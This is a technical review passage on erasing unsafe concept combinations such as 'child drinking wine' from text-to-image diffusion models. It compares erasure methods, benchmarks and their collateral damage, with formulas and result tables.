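The scores of the two dangerous pairings always add up to the same total as the scores of the two safe ones. If both dangerous pairings score above the threshold, that total is more than twice the threshold, so at least one safe pairing must also score above it. Using a separate detector for each dangerous pairing, and flagging an input if either detects its pairing, avoids this problem, but somebody has to know both pairings in advance.

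Two scenes can contain the same objects and differ only in how those objects are related. A child may stand beside a bottle of wine or drink from it. A score that depends only on which objects appear gives both scenes the same value, so no threshold can separate them. Anilkumar and colleagues focus on this case, describing their target as an object, a relation and a second object. The relation adds a third axis to the grid. With two people, two drinks and two relations (drinking and standing beside), the grid has eight cells, one of them unsafe. Erasing "wine" deletes four cells, three of them harmless. With 20 options on each axis, erasing one concept would delete 400 of 8,000 cells to remove one unsafe cell, although many of those cells would be nonsense.

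Treating "drinking" as one more concept and adding up the scores doesn't reliably identify an unsafe combination, because the total doesn't show who is drinking what. Nie and colleagues define a combination in roughly this way, as a conjunction $c_1 \land c_2 \land \cdots \land c_k$, and break down "kids drink wine" into kid, drink and wine. A picture of a family dinner where the mother drinks wine and the child drinks juice contains all three concepts, so it scores three out of three, although it is harmless. Nie and colleagues mostly avoid such scenes by assuming that each image shows only one combination.

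Suppose instead that a detector first matches each drink to the person drinking it, which is the hard part. At the dinner, it finds two triples, adult–drinking–wine and child–drinking–juice. Each matches the target, child–drinking–wine, in only two of three places. The relation is now a conjunction again, since the detector only has to check that all three parts appear in one triple, and a threshold of 2.5 matches is enough.

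A child drinking wine is strictly a relation, but the conjunction of "child", "drinking" and "wine" may often be a good enough approximation. If the only person in a picture is a child, and the picture shows wine and drinking, the child is almost certainly drinking the wine. The approximation gets worse as scenes get more crowded. It also fails if an editor leaves out the action and targets only "child" and "wine", because that pair covers every picture of a child at a table with a bottle of wine on it.

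### What a change to keys and values can separate

Closed-form editors such as UCE change only the key and value matrices. LocoEdit, another editor of this kind, restricts the change to the layers and attention heads most responsible for a concept, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Each matrix multiplies one word vector at a time, so its output depends on the other words in the prompt only through what that vector already contains, and it doesn't depend on the half-finished picture.

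This puts a limit on how selective the edit can be. Let $c$ be the vector for "child" in "child drinking wine" and $c'$ the vector for "child" in "child drinking juice". Write $\Delta W$ for the new matrix minus the old one, so that $\Delta W c$ is the change in the key or value of the word. Because $\Delta W c' = \Delta W c - \Delta W(c - c')$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \Delta W c' \rVert \;\geq\; \lVert \Delta W c \rVert - \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, \lVert c - c' \rVert$$

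Here $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch a vector. Gandikota and colleagues don't state this bound in their paper on UCE, but it follows from their edit being linear. An edit that changes "child" a lot in the unsafe prompt must change it almost as much in the harmless one, unless the text encoder puts the two vectors for "child" far apart or the edit is very large.

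Suppose the edit moves "child" by 10 units in the unsafe prompt, its vectors in the two prompts are 2 units apart, and $\Delta W$ stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1. Then "child" moves by at least 8 units in the harmless prompt. Keeping it in place there would require a stretch factor of at least 5. Such an edit is possible, but because it stretches strongly along the direction $c - c'$, it would tend to change other words whose vectors point partly that way.

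Later versions of UCE also penalize large edits. The penalty, which Gong and colleagues write as $\lambda_2 \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert_F^2$, grows with the square of the total change. If the two vectors for "child" were half as far apart, the smallest edit that could separate them completely would be twice as large, and its penalty would be four times as high. The formula is therefore likely to produce a compromise that only partly erases the unsafe prompt and somewhat damages the harmless one.

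How far apart the vectors are depends on the encoder and the word. If an encoder computes each vector only from the word itself and the words before it, "child" has exactly the same vector at the start of both prompts. Then $c = c'$, and the edit changes both equally. But the vector for "wine", at the end of the prompt, could differ between "child drinking wine" and "adult drinking wine", and this is the vector UCE would edit.

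An editor might try to use this difference by erasing "child drinking wine" and putting the three harmless prompts on UCE's preserve list. Let $e(\text{person, drink})$ be the vector of the last word in each prompt, and define

$$i = e(\text{child, wine}) - e(\text{child, juice}) - e(\text{adult, wine}) + e(\text{adult, juice})$$

If the edit leaves the keys and values of the three harmless vectors unchanged, then $\Delta W e(\text{child, wine}) = \Delta W i$. The edit can therefore act only on $i$, the part of the vector that comes from combining this person with this drink and that neither contributes separately. If the encoder just added one shift for "child" and another for "wine", $i$ would be zero and the edit would have no effect on the combination. This is the same identity as in the grid, applied to word vectors.

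A real text encoder is not linear, so $i$ is unlikely to be exactly zero. Anyone who has the encoder can calculate it from four prompts. The end-of-prompt marker would be another sensible place to measure $i$, because its vector can reflect everything earlier in the prompt, as it did for "puppy" in the MACE experiment. Only experiments can show whether $i$ is large enough for a precise edit.

The bound applies to any change in the key and value matrices, however it is made. RECE's repeated edits, the sparse edit in *Empty SPACE* and fine-tuning in small steps each amount to a single $\Delta W$, which is subject to the same bound.

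This limit applies to keys and values, not directly to images. The softmax in cross-attention and the layers after it are nonlinear, so a small difference in a key can sometimes produce a large difference in the image. A sizeable change in one word's value can also make little difference to the image because other words in the prompt supply the same content.

This argument doesn't apply to methods that train more of the network. ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention, and Gong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the denoising network when applying Concept Ablation to unsafe content. Layers outside cross-attention process the unfinished picture, where a child and a glass may already be visible together, and nonlinear layers can in principle respond to the two together without responding to either one alone. Self-attention very likely helps determine who holds the glass. But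 an editor who trains these layers still has to specify which cells to keep, and neither ESD's target nor Concept Ablation's usual target specifies them.

### One theme has many combinations

Even if an editor could perfectly remove a single combination, so that the model no longer drew a child drinking wine, a user could still ask for a boy drinking beer.

Nie and colleagues call what these pictures have in common their theme, which here is underage drinking. They aim to make the model much less likely to produce pictures of the theme, while keeping it almost as good at everything else. They point out that "there's no well-established list" of high-risk combinations for a developer to start from, as there is for single concepts such as nudity.

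Their own example gives some idea of how long such a list would be. A language model supplied synonyms and more specific terms for each part of "kids drink wine". Counting the originals, there are seven terms for the child (including toddler and adolescent), six for drinking (including sip and gulp) and seven for the wine (including rosé). Choosing one of each gives $7 \times 6 \times 7 = 294$ phrases, none of which includes "boy" or "beer". That is almost three times the 100 artists' names that UCE erased with little damage, and artists' names are easier to erase because the editor doesn't have to preserve nearly identical harmless phrases.

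The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A small team could decide in a few days which of the 1,000 concepts are unsafe, but it could never review all the triples. Most triples would be meaningless or obviously harmless, but a person or program would still have to find the few unsafe ones.

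Nie and colleagues built a test set called HarmfulCmb, which covers ten themes with 100 combinations each. They had ChatGPT suggest the combinations, generated images from them and checked by eye that the images fitted the theme. They stopped at 100 per theme, so a theme may have more combinations than the test set includes. They say that checking the data took a lot of labour, which limited the range of themes.

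People may also disagree about which themes belong on the list. Half of the ten themes concern minors doing something that is dangerous or illegal for them, and few people would object to including those. Another theme is Muslims drinking alcohol. A picture of this may be offensive, a factual illustration or unremarkable, depending on its purpose and who is looking at it. Even underage drinking can be hard to identify, because the legal drinking age differs between countries and a generated person has no actual age.

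The list would not stay complete either. Zhang and colleagues call the space of unsafe combinations open-ended, because a new meme or cultural association can make a previously harmless pairing offensive. An editor would then have to change the model's weights again without undoing earlier erasures.

One experiment in the same work suggests that a system can learn more than a fixed list of unsafe concept pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained an image detector called MultiHeaded on such pairs. Before this training, it caught 21.46% of the unsafe images. Afterwards it caught 90.56% of those showing pairs used in training, but only 68.26% of those showing new pairs. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the drop, and a filter that misses almost a third of unsafe images is not good enough. But 68.26% is more than three times the original figure, so some of what the detector learned carried over to new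 pairs. The data contain only 51 pairs, about half of which were available for training, so a more varied set might narrow the gap. Recognising a new unsafe pair is easier than removing it from a generator, though, because a detector's mistakes don't damage the generator's ability to draw children or wine.

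## What happens when these methods are aimed at a combination?

When an editor uses a single-concept method to erase a combination, the model may still draw the same theme if a prompt words it differently, or it may lose the ability to draw the harmless parts. Nie and colleagues tested for both failures by editing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ESD, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not, UCE and SalUn, using code collected by the UnlearnCanvas project. They compared these five baselines with their own method, CoGFD, which uses a language model to list related combinations and then discourages the generator, through training, from drawing the parts together.

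### Does the edit cover the whole theme?

For each of the ten themes in HarmfulCmb, Nie and colleagues edited the model with one combination and tested it on the other 99. For underage drinking, they edited with "child drinking wine". The test prompts include one describing a young person drinking from a wine glass and another describing an underage teenager with a cocktail. The cocktail prompt doesn't contain "child", "drinking" or "wine", so an edit that depends on those words would probably have little effect on it.

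The researchers generated five images from each test prompt, 495 in all, and people judged whether the images fitted the theme. In all ten themes, the model edited with CoGFD produced fewer inappropriate images than the models edited with the baseline methods.

It is hard to tell how large the difference was because the results appear only in a bar chart whose axis is labeled "Numbers", with ticks up to 80. The caption refers to inappropriate images, but the bars could count either images or prompts. If they count images, 80 would be 16% of the 495, and even the worst baseline would have removed the theme from most pictures. If they count prompts, 80 would be 81% of the 99, and a baseline at that level would have achieved very little. The chart also has no bar for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much any baseline improved on it.

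The judging is another weak point. With six methods and ten themes, the judges would have had 29,700 images to look at. The paper doesn't say how many judges there were or whether they knew which method had produced each image.

CoGFD also had an advantage over the baselines. It used GPT-4 to expand "child drinking wine" into a list of related combinations, while the baselines received a single combination. The test prompts came from ChatGPT, so they may well resemble CoGFD's list. It would have been fairer to give the baselines the same list, which at least UCE could have handled. Nie and colleagues don't report such a run. Their test is good evidence that one phrase doesn't cover a theme, but weaker evidence of what the older methods could do with a better description of the theme.

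Poor coverage also occurs when erasing single concepts. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) gives an example in which erasing "mammal" with earlier methods can still leave a particular kind of mammal in the picture.

A coverage test on its own also gives high scores to damaged models. For example, a model that could no longer draw children at all would pass on almost every prompt about underage drinking.

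### Does the model keep the parts?

Nie and colleagues measured the damage using the harmless grid of objects and painting styles in UnlearnCanvas. They chose ten objects and ten styles and erased each of the 100 combinations separately. After each erasure, they prompted the edited model for other combinations and used classifiers to check whether the object and the style were recognisable. Before any editing, accuracy was 98.8%.

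The table gives the average accuracy after erasure, in percent. "Shared" means the requested image had the same object or the same style as the erased combination. "Unrelated" means it had neither.

| Method | Object, shared | Object, unrelated | Style, shared | Style, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.65 | 96.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
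| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |

Suppose the erased combination is a dog in Van Gogh's style. After SalUn, dogs in other styles would be as recognisable as unrelated objects, but Van Gogh's style would be recognisable on other objects less than half the time, 46 percentage points below unrelated styles. Forget-Me-Not has a weaker, opposite pattern. Dogs in other styles would be recognisable 21 points less often than unrelated objects, while Van Gogh's style on other objects would be only about 6 points below unrelated styles.

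Nie and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to erase a combination by removing one of its concepts. This fits SalUn and, less strongly, Forget-Me-Not, but not ESD, which heavily damages both concepts. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of damage in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. ESD bases its target on an empty prompt, which carries no information about what the scene should contain. In their example, erasing "nudity" this way also disrupts "person". For a dog in Van Gogh's style, the empty prompt preserves neither the dog nor the painting. Concept Ablation and UCE do moderate damage, which affects styles more than objects.

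In the same experiment, however, the baselines' edits were partly specific to the combination, although nobody had designed them to be. Nie and colleagues kept tuning each model until the classifiers recognised neither the object nor the style in images of the erased combination. SalUn's models therefore drew no recognisable dog when the prompt asked for one in Van Gogh's style, but they drew 91.6% of dogs correctly in other styles. The style was damaged more, but it was still recognisable in 42.8% of images of other objects. So the edits did not simply weaken each concept by a fixed amount regardless of the prompt.

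UCE's accuracies of 87.3% and 73.1% are the most surprising. They would mean that the text encoder's vectors for a word differ enough between prompts to allow a fairly selective edit. However, UnlearnCanvas had reported only about 5% in its own test of UCE on single combinations. Both papers used the same benchmark, and Nie and colleagues used UnlearnCanvas's code. The two papers may have measured slightly different things, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A difference in how strongly each group set the edit seems more plausible. Until somebody explains the gap, UCE's results on combinations could support either a fairly optimistic conclusion or a very pessimistic one.

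Ordinary measures of image quality would miss much of the damage. Nie and colleagues separately tested the models on everyday captions using FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. FID against real photographs rose from 14.55 for the original model to 15.21 for ESD and 15.73 for UCE. The CLIP score fell from 30.90 to 30.06 for ESD and 30.15 for UCE. Everyday captions rarely mention the specific objects and styles that an edit has damaged, so these figures alone would suggest that ESD had done little harm.

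### From dogs and styles to children and wine

The accuracies above all come from pairs of an object and a style, which are easy to measure because UnlearnCanvas comes with trained classifiers for both. But a style is an unusual part of a combination because it affects the whole picture, whereas a glass of wine occupies one region. A pair such as a dog and Van Gogh's style also has no action connecting its parts, as drinking connects a person to the wine.

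In a case study on a pair of objects, Nie and colleagues erased "child & flowers" and looked at images from nine prompts: three with both, three with only a child, such as a child playing with a ball, and three with only flowers, such as a vase on a table. They report that CoGFD removed the combination more generally than the baselines did and better preserved the child and the flowers on their own. Three prompts of each kind are too few to measure the difference, so the case study only illustrates it.

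The paper reports another example in which the baselines erased a cat in sketch style, and none of the edited models could then draw in sketch style at all. But Forget-Me-Not preserved shared styles in nearly 90% of images on average. The example is much worse than that method's typical result, which suggests some caution about relying on examples.

The tests on underage drinking and on the UnlearnCanvas grid also don't measure how well an edited model draws children with juice or adults with wine. The first measures how often the model still draws underage drinking, and the second measures preservation on harmless paintings. The paper shows sample images of kids and of wine after each edit but reports no accuracy for them. The baselines may lose "wine" in the way that SalUn loses a style, but these experiments don't establish it.

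### When should the tuning stop?

The rule for ending each edit may have made the baselines look worse than they are. If $A_{\text{object}}$ and $A_{\text{style}}$ are the classifiers' accuracies on images of the erased combination, Nie and colleagues continued until

$$A_{\text{object}} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\text{style}} = 0$$

But a combination is gone as soon as either accuracy reaches zero, since a dog in another style is no longer a dog in Van Gogh's style. In the running example, the rule would require a picture with neither a child nor wine, although a child drinking juice would be safe and probably better.

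If a method removes the style after 200 steps and the object after 500, the last 300 steps don't make the combination rarer, but they can further damage the model's images of dogs in general. The comparison wasn't openly unfair, since CoGFD had to satisfy the same rule. However, CoGFD's training objective includes a term that preserves each part, so extra steps should do less damage. The rule very likely widened CoGFD's lead, though finding out by how much would require repeating the test.

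A better design would stop each method when the combination first disappears, or plot accuracy on the parts against accuracy on the combination throughout tuning. The plot would also let a developer choose an acceptable compromise. It isn't clear what the existing rule meant for UCE, which has no training steps to stop.

The results also depend on the baselines' settings, and Nie and colleagues don't report what UCE's preserve list contained or which anchor Concept Ablation used. If they left out the preserve list, or the extra training on each part that Kumari and colleagues had used for their one combination, they compared a method that was given the parts to keep with one that wasn't. The comparison would still fairly show what happens when somebody enters a combination into an unmodified tool, but not that the underlying approach is unsuitable.

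### Do the whole and its parts get worse together?

In their last comparison, Nie and colleagues followed the models during tuning. They saved each model at several points and calculated two CLIP scores, one for the combination and one for its parts. Then they measured how closely the two moved together, using the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

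Here $x_i$ is the score for the combination at point $i$, $y_i$ is the score for the parts, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. If the parts get worse in exact proportion to the combination, $r$ is 1, or 100 on the paper's scale. CoGFD had the lowest correlation, 81.8, while four baselines (ESD, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not and SalUn) had correlations between 88.5 and 99.2. UCE isn't in this comparison, presumably because it has no gradual tuning to follow.

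Nie and colleagues take CoGFD's lower correlation as evidence that it separates a combination from its parts. But correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far each one moves. Suppose two methods both reduce the combination's score from 31 to 21. One also reduces the parts' score from 30 to 20, which would be disastrous, while the other reduces it only to 29, which users might not notice. If the scores decline linearly under both methods, both have a correlation of exactly 100.

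A baseline with a correlation of 99 may therefore have harmed the parts seriously or hardly at all. The plots of the individual scores are more useful because they show how much each score fell. According to Nie and colleagues, the plots show that CoGFD, unlike Forget-Me-Not, lowers the score for the combination without lowering the scores for its parts. This evidence still depends on the CLIP score, which is a rough guide to whether a relation is present in an image.

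### Have other researchers found the same?

Mansi and colleagues provide a partial check. They also tracked the CLIP scores of combinations and their parts during tuning, and with SalUn the scores of the parts fell as well, which agrees with the earlier result that SalUn harms what it should keep. But they used the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they too had their own method to promote, TRuST. In their comparison, TRuST preserves the parts better than CoGFD and removes the combination in about half as many steps.

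The winner of the first comparison lost the second, which is common when a method's inventors also run the test. The two papers also describe CoGFD differently. Mansi and colleagues say it fine-tunes the entire model, whereas Nie and colleagues say they changed only the cross-attention layers. If Mansi and colleagues did tune every weight, they tested a different and probably more destructive version.

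Xie and colleagues say in their survey that harmful combinations of harmless concepts, such as "boys" and "beer", require specialised approaches. The method they name for this purpose is CoGFD itself, so the survey isn't independent support.

The results would be more convincing if someone without a competing method repeated the test. Eval-learn provides part of the software, a version of CoGFD for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its built-in prompts cover only the single concepts "nudity" and "violence". To repeat the test on underage drinking, a researcher would have to supply the combinations.

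The generator's age also limits the results. Gao, Lu and colleagues say in *EraseAnything* that erasure methods designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 transfer poorly to Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and Jiang and colleagues found much the same for Z-Image. On such a model, a baseline might fail at a combination for reasons unrelated to combinations. The percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore poorly predict results on newer generators, even if the underlying problem of shared parts remains.

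Erasing a single concept can also go wrong when the prompt names several objects. The 2026 paper on semantic surgery gives the example of prompting a model for a yellow car and a green tree after "car" has supposedly been erased. ESD can leave the car in the picture. Another method removes the car but transfers its colour to the tree. These examples were chosen to motivate a new method, so they don't show how often either failure occurs, but they suggest that testing an edit only on single-object prompts isn't enough.

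*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid of prompts that would suit a fairer test. It combines each object with up to three attributes (size, colour and material), from "car" to "small red wooden car", which gives 64 prompts per object. Under the paper's definition, an edit should erase the target and every more specific version of it. For "red car", that means 16 of the 64 prompts, and the other 48 should still produce cars. The same set of images would then measure both coverage and preservation, so a method that erased cars altogether would score poorly on preservation.

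## What else disappears when one concept is erased?

Erasing even a single concept can remove harmless content too. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) used seven different methods to remove Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then asked each edited model for a photo of a banana. The original model drew a recognisable banana in 8 of 10 images, compared with 4 after MACE, 2 after ESD and 1 after Receler. In the published MACE example, the banana is the wrong colour.

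When an editor erases "wine", even a perfectly precise method would remove an adult's glass of wine, because that picture contains the target. A banana doesn't contain Pikachu, so losing bananas when "Pikachu" is erased is collateral damage that a better method might prevent. According to Moon and colleagues, earlier evaluations mostly checked whether the target was gone and whether images still looked good, which can miss this kind of damage.

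### Neighbouring concepts

Moon and colleagues chose 33 targets: ten celebrities, the styles of ten artists, ten pieces of intellectual property such as cartoon characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each target, they took the 100 words from WordNet, a database of English words, that CLIP rated most similar to it. They generated ten images for each word and measured how often the images showed what the word named.

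The unedited model succeeded in 59.2% of images, compared with 53.5% after UCE, 52.8% after Concept Ablation, 26.0% after ESD and 13.1% after Selective Amnesia, an older method that needs hundreds of hours of computing. UCE and Concept Ablation also erased less of the target, which still appeared in 25.0% and 30.1% of images, down from 64.9% before editing. But weak erasure doesn't fully explain why they did less damage. On cartoon characters and similar targets, UCE cut the target's appearances from 68.3% to 3.4%, while success on neighbouring words fell only from 57.8% to 50.3%. UCE barely erased unsafe content, so its good preservation there means little.

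In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) chose neighbours by their relation to the target concept. Their benchmark, EraseBench, contains more than 100 concepts and tests, for example, whether a model can still generate a tiger after "cat" is erased, or a guppy after "goldfish" is erased. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to classify the images.

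Before erasure, CLIP recognised 85.0% of the objects visually similar to the target. Afterwards it recognised 82.7% with UCE and between 64% and 67% with each of the other four methods. Recognition of artists with similar styles fell further, from 69.0% to 61.0% with UCE and to 22.8% with Receler. But UCE also erased less of what it was meant to, leaving the target object recognisable in 41.8% of images, compared with 8.1% for Receler.

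CLIP might be unreliable on such images, so Amara and colleagues also asked 11 people at their own institution to compare pictures of concepts nobody had meant to erase. The participants mostly preferred the original model's pictures to those from UCE and AdvUnlearn, and saw fewer distortions in the original model's.

Erasing a concept does more damage to the concepts most similar to it. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, erased individual dog breeds, flower species and bird species. ESD removed all nine targets completely, but a classifier recognised their five nearest neighbours in only 4% to 48% of images, depending on the target. When concepts were sorted by similarity to the target, ESD's accuracy began to fall at about 78% similarity, while that of SPM, one of the lighter methods, began to fall at about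 90%.

Erasing one concept usually has little effect on how well a model draws unrelated ones. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased one concept at a time and tested the edited model on 25 concepts, generating 500 images for each. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected most vehicles or buildings. But images of the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells, got worse whatever the researchers erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time.

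Both findings count against erasing "child drinking wine" as if it were one concept. Its closest neighbours are an adult drinking wine and a child drinking juice, so the damage would probably be greatest in the scenes the editor wants to keep. Older generators also draw scenes with several objects badly even before any erasure, and these scenes may be as easily damaged as the oboe.

### Concepts that share a picture

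Two concepts can be close because they look alike, but also because they tend to appear in the same pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, study harmless concepts of this second kind. Nude pictures contain people, many Van Goghs contain stars, and pictures of tench, a fish, contain fresh water. The paper's title gives these companions the abbreviation CARE, and its CARE score measures whether they survive:

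$$\text{CARE score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{CLIP}(x_s, w^*) = \max_{w \in \{w^*\}\cup O}\text{CLIP}(x_s, w)\right]$$

Here $w^*$ is the companion, such as "person", and $x_1, \dots, x_S$ are images that the edited model generates from prompts for $w^*$. $O$ is a list of 80 names of everyday objects. An image counts as a success if CLIP matches it to $w^*$ better than to any other word on the list, and the score is the share of successes.

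Removing nudity lowered the score for "person" from 0.97 to 0.36 with AdvUnlearn and to 0.11 with STEREO, a method that trains against attempts to recover the erased concept. In the paper's examples, a request for an ordinary person no longer produces one. Most methods didn't have this problem, and the score was 0.89 with ESD, 0.95 with MACE and 0.96 with SPM. But although MACE preserved "person" when it removed nudity, erasing Van Gogh's style with it lowered the score for "stars" from 0.89 to 0.05.

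Some methods may have spared "person" because they only hid the nudity. Kim and colleagues attacked the edited models by searching for a new word vector that brings nudity back. The attack succeeded in 61.8% of attempts against MACE, 53.4% against ESD and 19.6% against STEREO. But heavy damage to other concepts doesn't guarantee thorough erasure. AdvUnlearn lost people and still produced nudity in 65.5% of attempts.

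The CARE score correlates well with human counts of the companions (0.905). It is less clear how much the score depends on CLIP. Kim and colleagues recalculated it with SigLIP, another model that matches images and text, and report that the ranking of methods stayed the same. But their table gives AdvUnlearn 0.80 under SigLIP, the highest of all and well above the unedited model's 0.47. This may be a misprint, but the printed figures contradict the claim. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* measures the same failure by counting images with no recognisable person after nudity erasure.

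Erasing a concept seems to do less damage to concepts often mentioned with it than to concepts that appear in pictures with it. EraseBench includes pairs that are often mentioned together, and tests, for example, whether erasing the sun also erases the moon. Recognition of the concepts that weren't targeted fell from 88.5% to 86.1% with UCE and to between 57.5% and 70.7% with the other methods.

Moon and colleagues also gave the edited models prompts that mentioned the target concept together with other things, and used a vision-language model to check whether the other things appeared. They appeared in 56.4% of cases with the original model and in 49.7% to 60.1% with the edited ones. Some methods may have improved this figure because the generator had one less thing to draw. The test didn't include unsafe content, but it shows that erasing one concept usually leaves the other things in a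 prompt about as likely to appear as before.

### Colours, counts and positions

Erasing a concept can also damage a model's ability to put a scene together. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 17 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the edited models on prompts unrelated to nudity, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The prompts came from T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two benchmarks that check whether objects appear in the right colours, numbers and positions. They also rewrote prompts that had asked for nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", and checked how well the resulting images matched the new prompts.

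The table gives the share of nudity removed and, for three tests, the change from the unedited model, all in percent. The composition column averages the eight categories of T2I-CompBench++, and the two-object test is part of GenEval.

| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Two objects | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −14.7 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 | −23.7 | −1.8 |
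| Receler | 95.0 | −6.7 | −26.6 | −4.0 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5 | −31.7 | −9.2 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6 | −30.9 | −36.6 |
| SalUn | 100.0 | −48.2 | −89.9 | −74.4 |
| EraseDiff | 100.0 | −83.7 | −99.3 | −92.7 |

The two-object results matter most for combinations. After a UCE edit aimed at nudity, the model drew single objects as well as before, at 92.8% compared with 92.5%, but it drew two requested objects together in only 26.8% of images, down from 35.1%. The average composition score does not show this drop in ordinary combinations.

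Across all 17 methods, scores fell by an average of 41.4% for object positions, 29.4% for colours and 22.9% for counting. The fall for positions was small in absolute terms, because the original model scored only 0.117 in that category. It placed objects correctly in 3.3% of GenEval's images.

Erasure seems to have done the least damage to relations other than position, such as one thing holding another, where scores fell by an average of 6.6%. That would be encouraging for a scene of somebody drinking something, but the measure may not be sensitive enough to show the damage. EraseDiff's images failed nearly every other test but still kept almost two thirds of the original score in this category.

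The damage that erasing a concept does to composition depends more on the choice of method than on how much the method erases. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, six methods removed all the nudity, but their average composition scores fell by between 2.8% and 83.7%. MACE removed less nudity than UCE and did far more damage. Very aggressive methods can clearly damage a generator badly, but these figures don't establish the consistent trade-off between erasure and composition that the researchers report.

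### Edits designed to spare the rest

If damage depends on the method, an editor could look for one that protects a target's neighbours. Thakral and colleagues designed FADE for this purpose. To erase a breed of dog, the program first generates images of many concepts, averages the image vectors for each one, and picks the five concepts whose averages are closest to the target's. It then trains a small LoRA module with three losses:

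$$L = \lambda_{\text{er}} L_{\text{er}} + \lambda_{\text{adj}} L_{\text{adj}} + \lambda_{\text{guid}} L_{\text{guid}}$$

The adjacency loss $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalises any change in the noise predictions for the five neighbours. The guidance loss $L_{\text{guid}}$ moves the prediction for the target towards that for a neutral concept. The erasing loss compares two distances:

$$L_{\text{er}} = \max\left(0,\; D_{\text{neighbours}} - D_{\text{target}} + \delta\right)$$

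$D_{\text{neighbours}}$ is the average squared distance from the new prediction for the target to the old predictions for its neighbours, and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the distance from the new prediction to the old predictions for the target. The loss is zero when $D_{\text{neighbours}}$ is smaller than $D_{\text{target}}$ by at least the margin $\delta$.

FADE removed at least 99.6% of each of the nine breeds and species, and the classifier still recognised the neighbours in 90% to 97% of images, which is much better than ESD. But on a scale that combines erasure and retention, FADE scored only 59.5 when 40 people judged the images, compared with about 95 to 99 in the automatic tests. It still beat the runner-up, Concept Ablation, which scored 49.4.

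Of the three losses, the adjacency loss is meant to protect the target's neighbours, but it also turned out to be needed for erasing the target. Without it, accuracy on the neighbours of one spaniel fell from 92.6% to 80.2%, and erasure of the spaniel fell from 99.6% to 25.4%.

Protecting similar concepts can bring back the erased one. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the retain set one by one, images of the other animals improved but the cat gradually reappeared. FADE avoided this with dogs, so it isn't inevitable. But for "child drinking wine", the retain set would have to include scenes that together contain every part of the target.

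Kim and colleagues propose ReCARE to protect concepts that often appear alongside the target and are lost when it is erased. ReCARE identifies these concepts from images of the target, using CLIP to find the words that best fit the images and keeping the most frequent ones. It groups these words into clusters, discards the clusters closest to and furthest from the target, and removes any remaining words that still resemble the target. It then trains the model to keep its predictions for the remaining words the same, while moving its predictions for the target towards those words and away from the erased content.

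After ReCARE erased nudity, the score for "person" was 0.94, and the word-vector attack succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts, the lowest rate of any method tested. The whole process took about half an hour. When erasing nudity, however, ReCARE's filter discards "body" as too close to the target. If an editor applied the method to pictures of children drinking wine, the filter could wrongly discard "wine" for the same reason.

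*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduces covariance-aware retained-subspace erasure, also abbreviated CARE but unrelated to the CARE score. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It builds on AdaVD, which records the target's value vector $t$ in each cross-attention layer and subtracts the part of each prompt word's value that points along $t$. If the target is Snoopy, $t$ also contains much of what cartoons have in common, so AdaVD can damage images of Mickey Mouse too.

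Covariance-aware erasure subtracts along a different direction:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, usually six, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to protect them. Suppose $t$ has one unit of general cartoon style and one unit of a feature found only in Snoopy. If the kept concepts have an average squared component of 4 along the style direction and 0 along the Snoopy direction, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula divides the style component by 4.5 and the Snoopy component by 0.5. The new direction has components of about 0.2 and 2, so the subtraction mostly removes what is specific to Snoopy.

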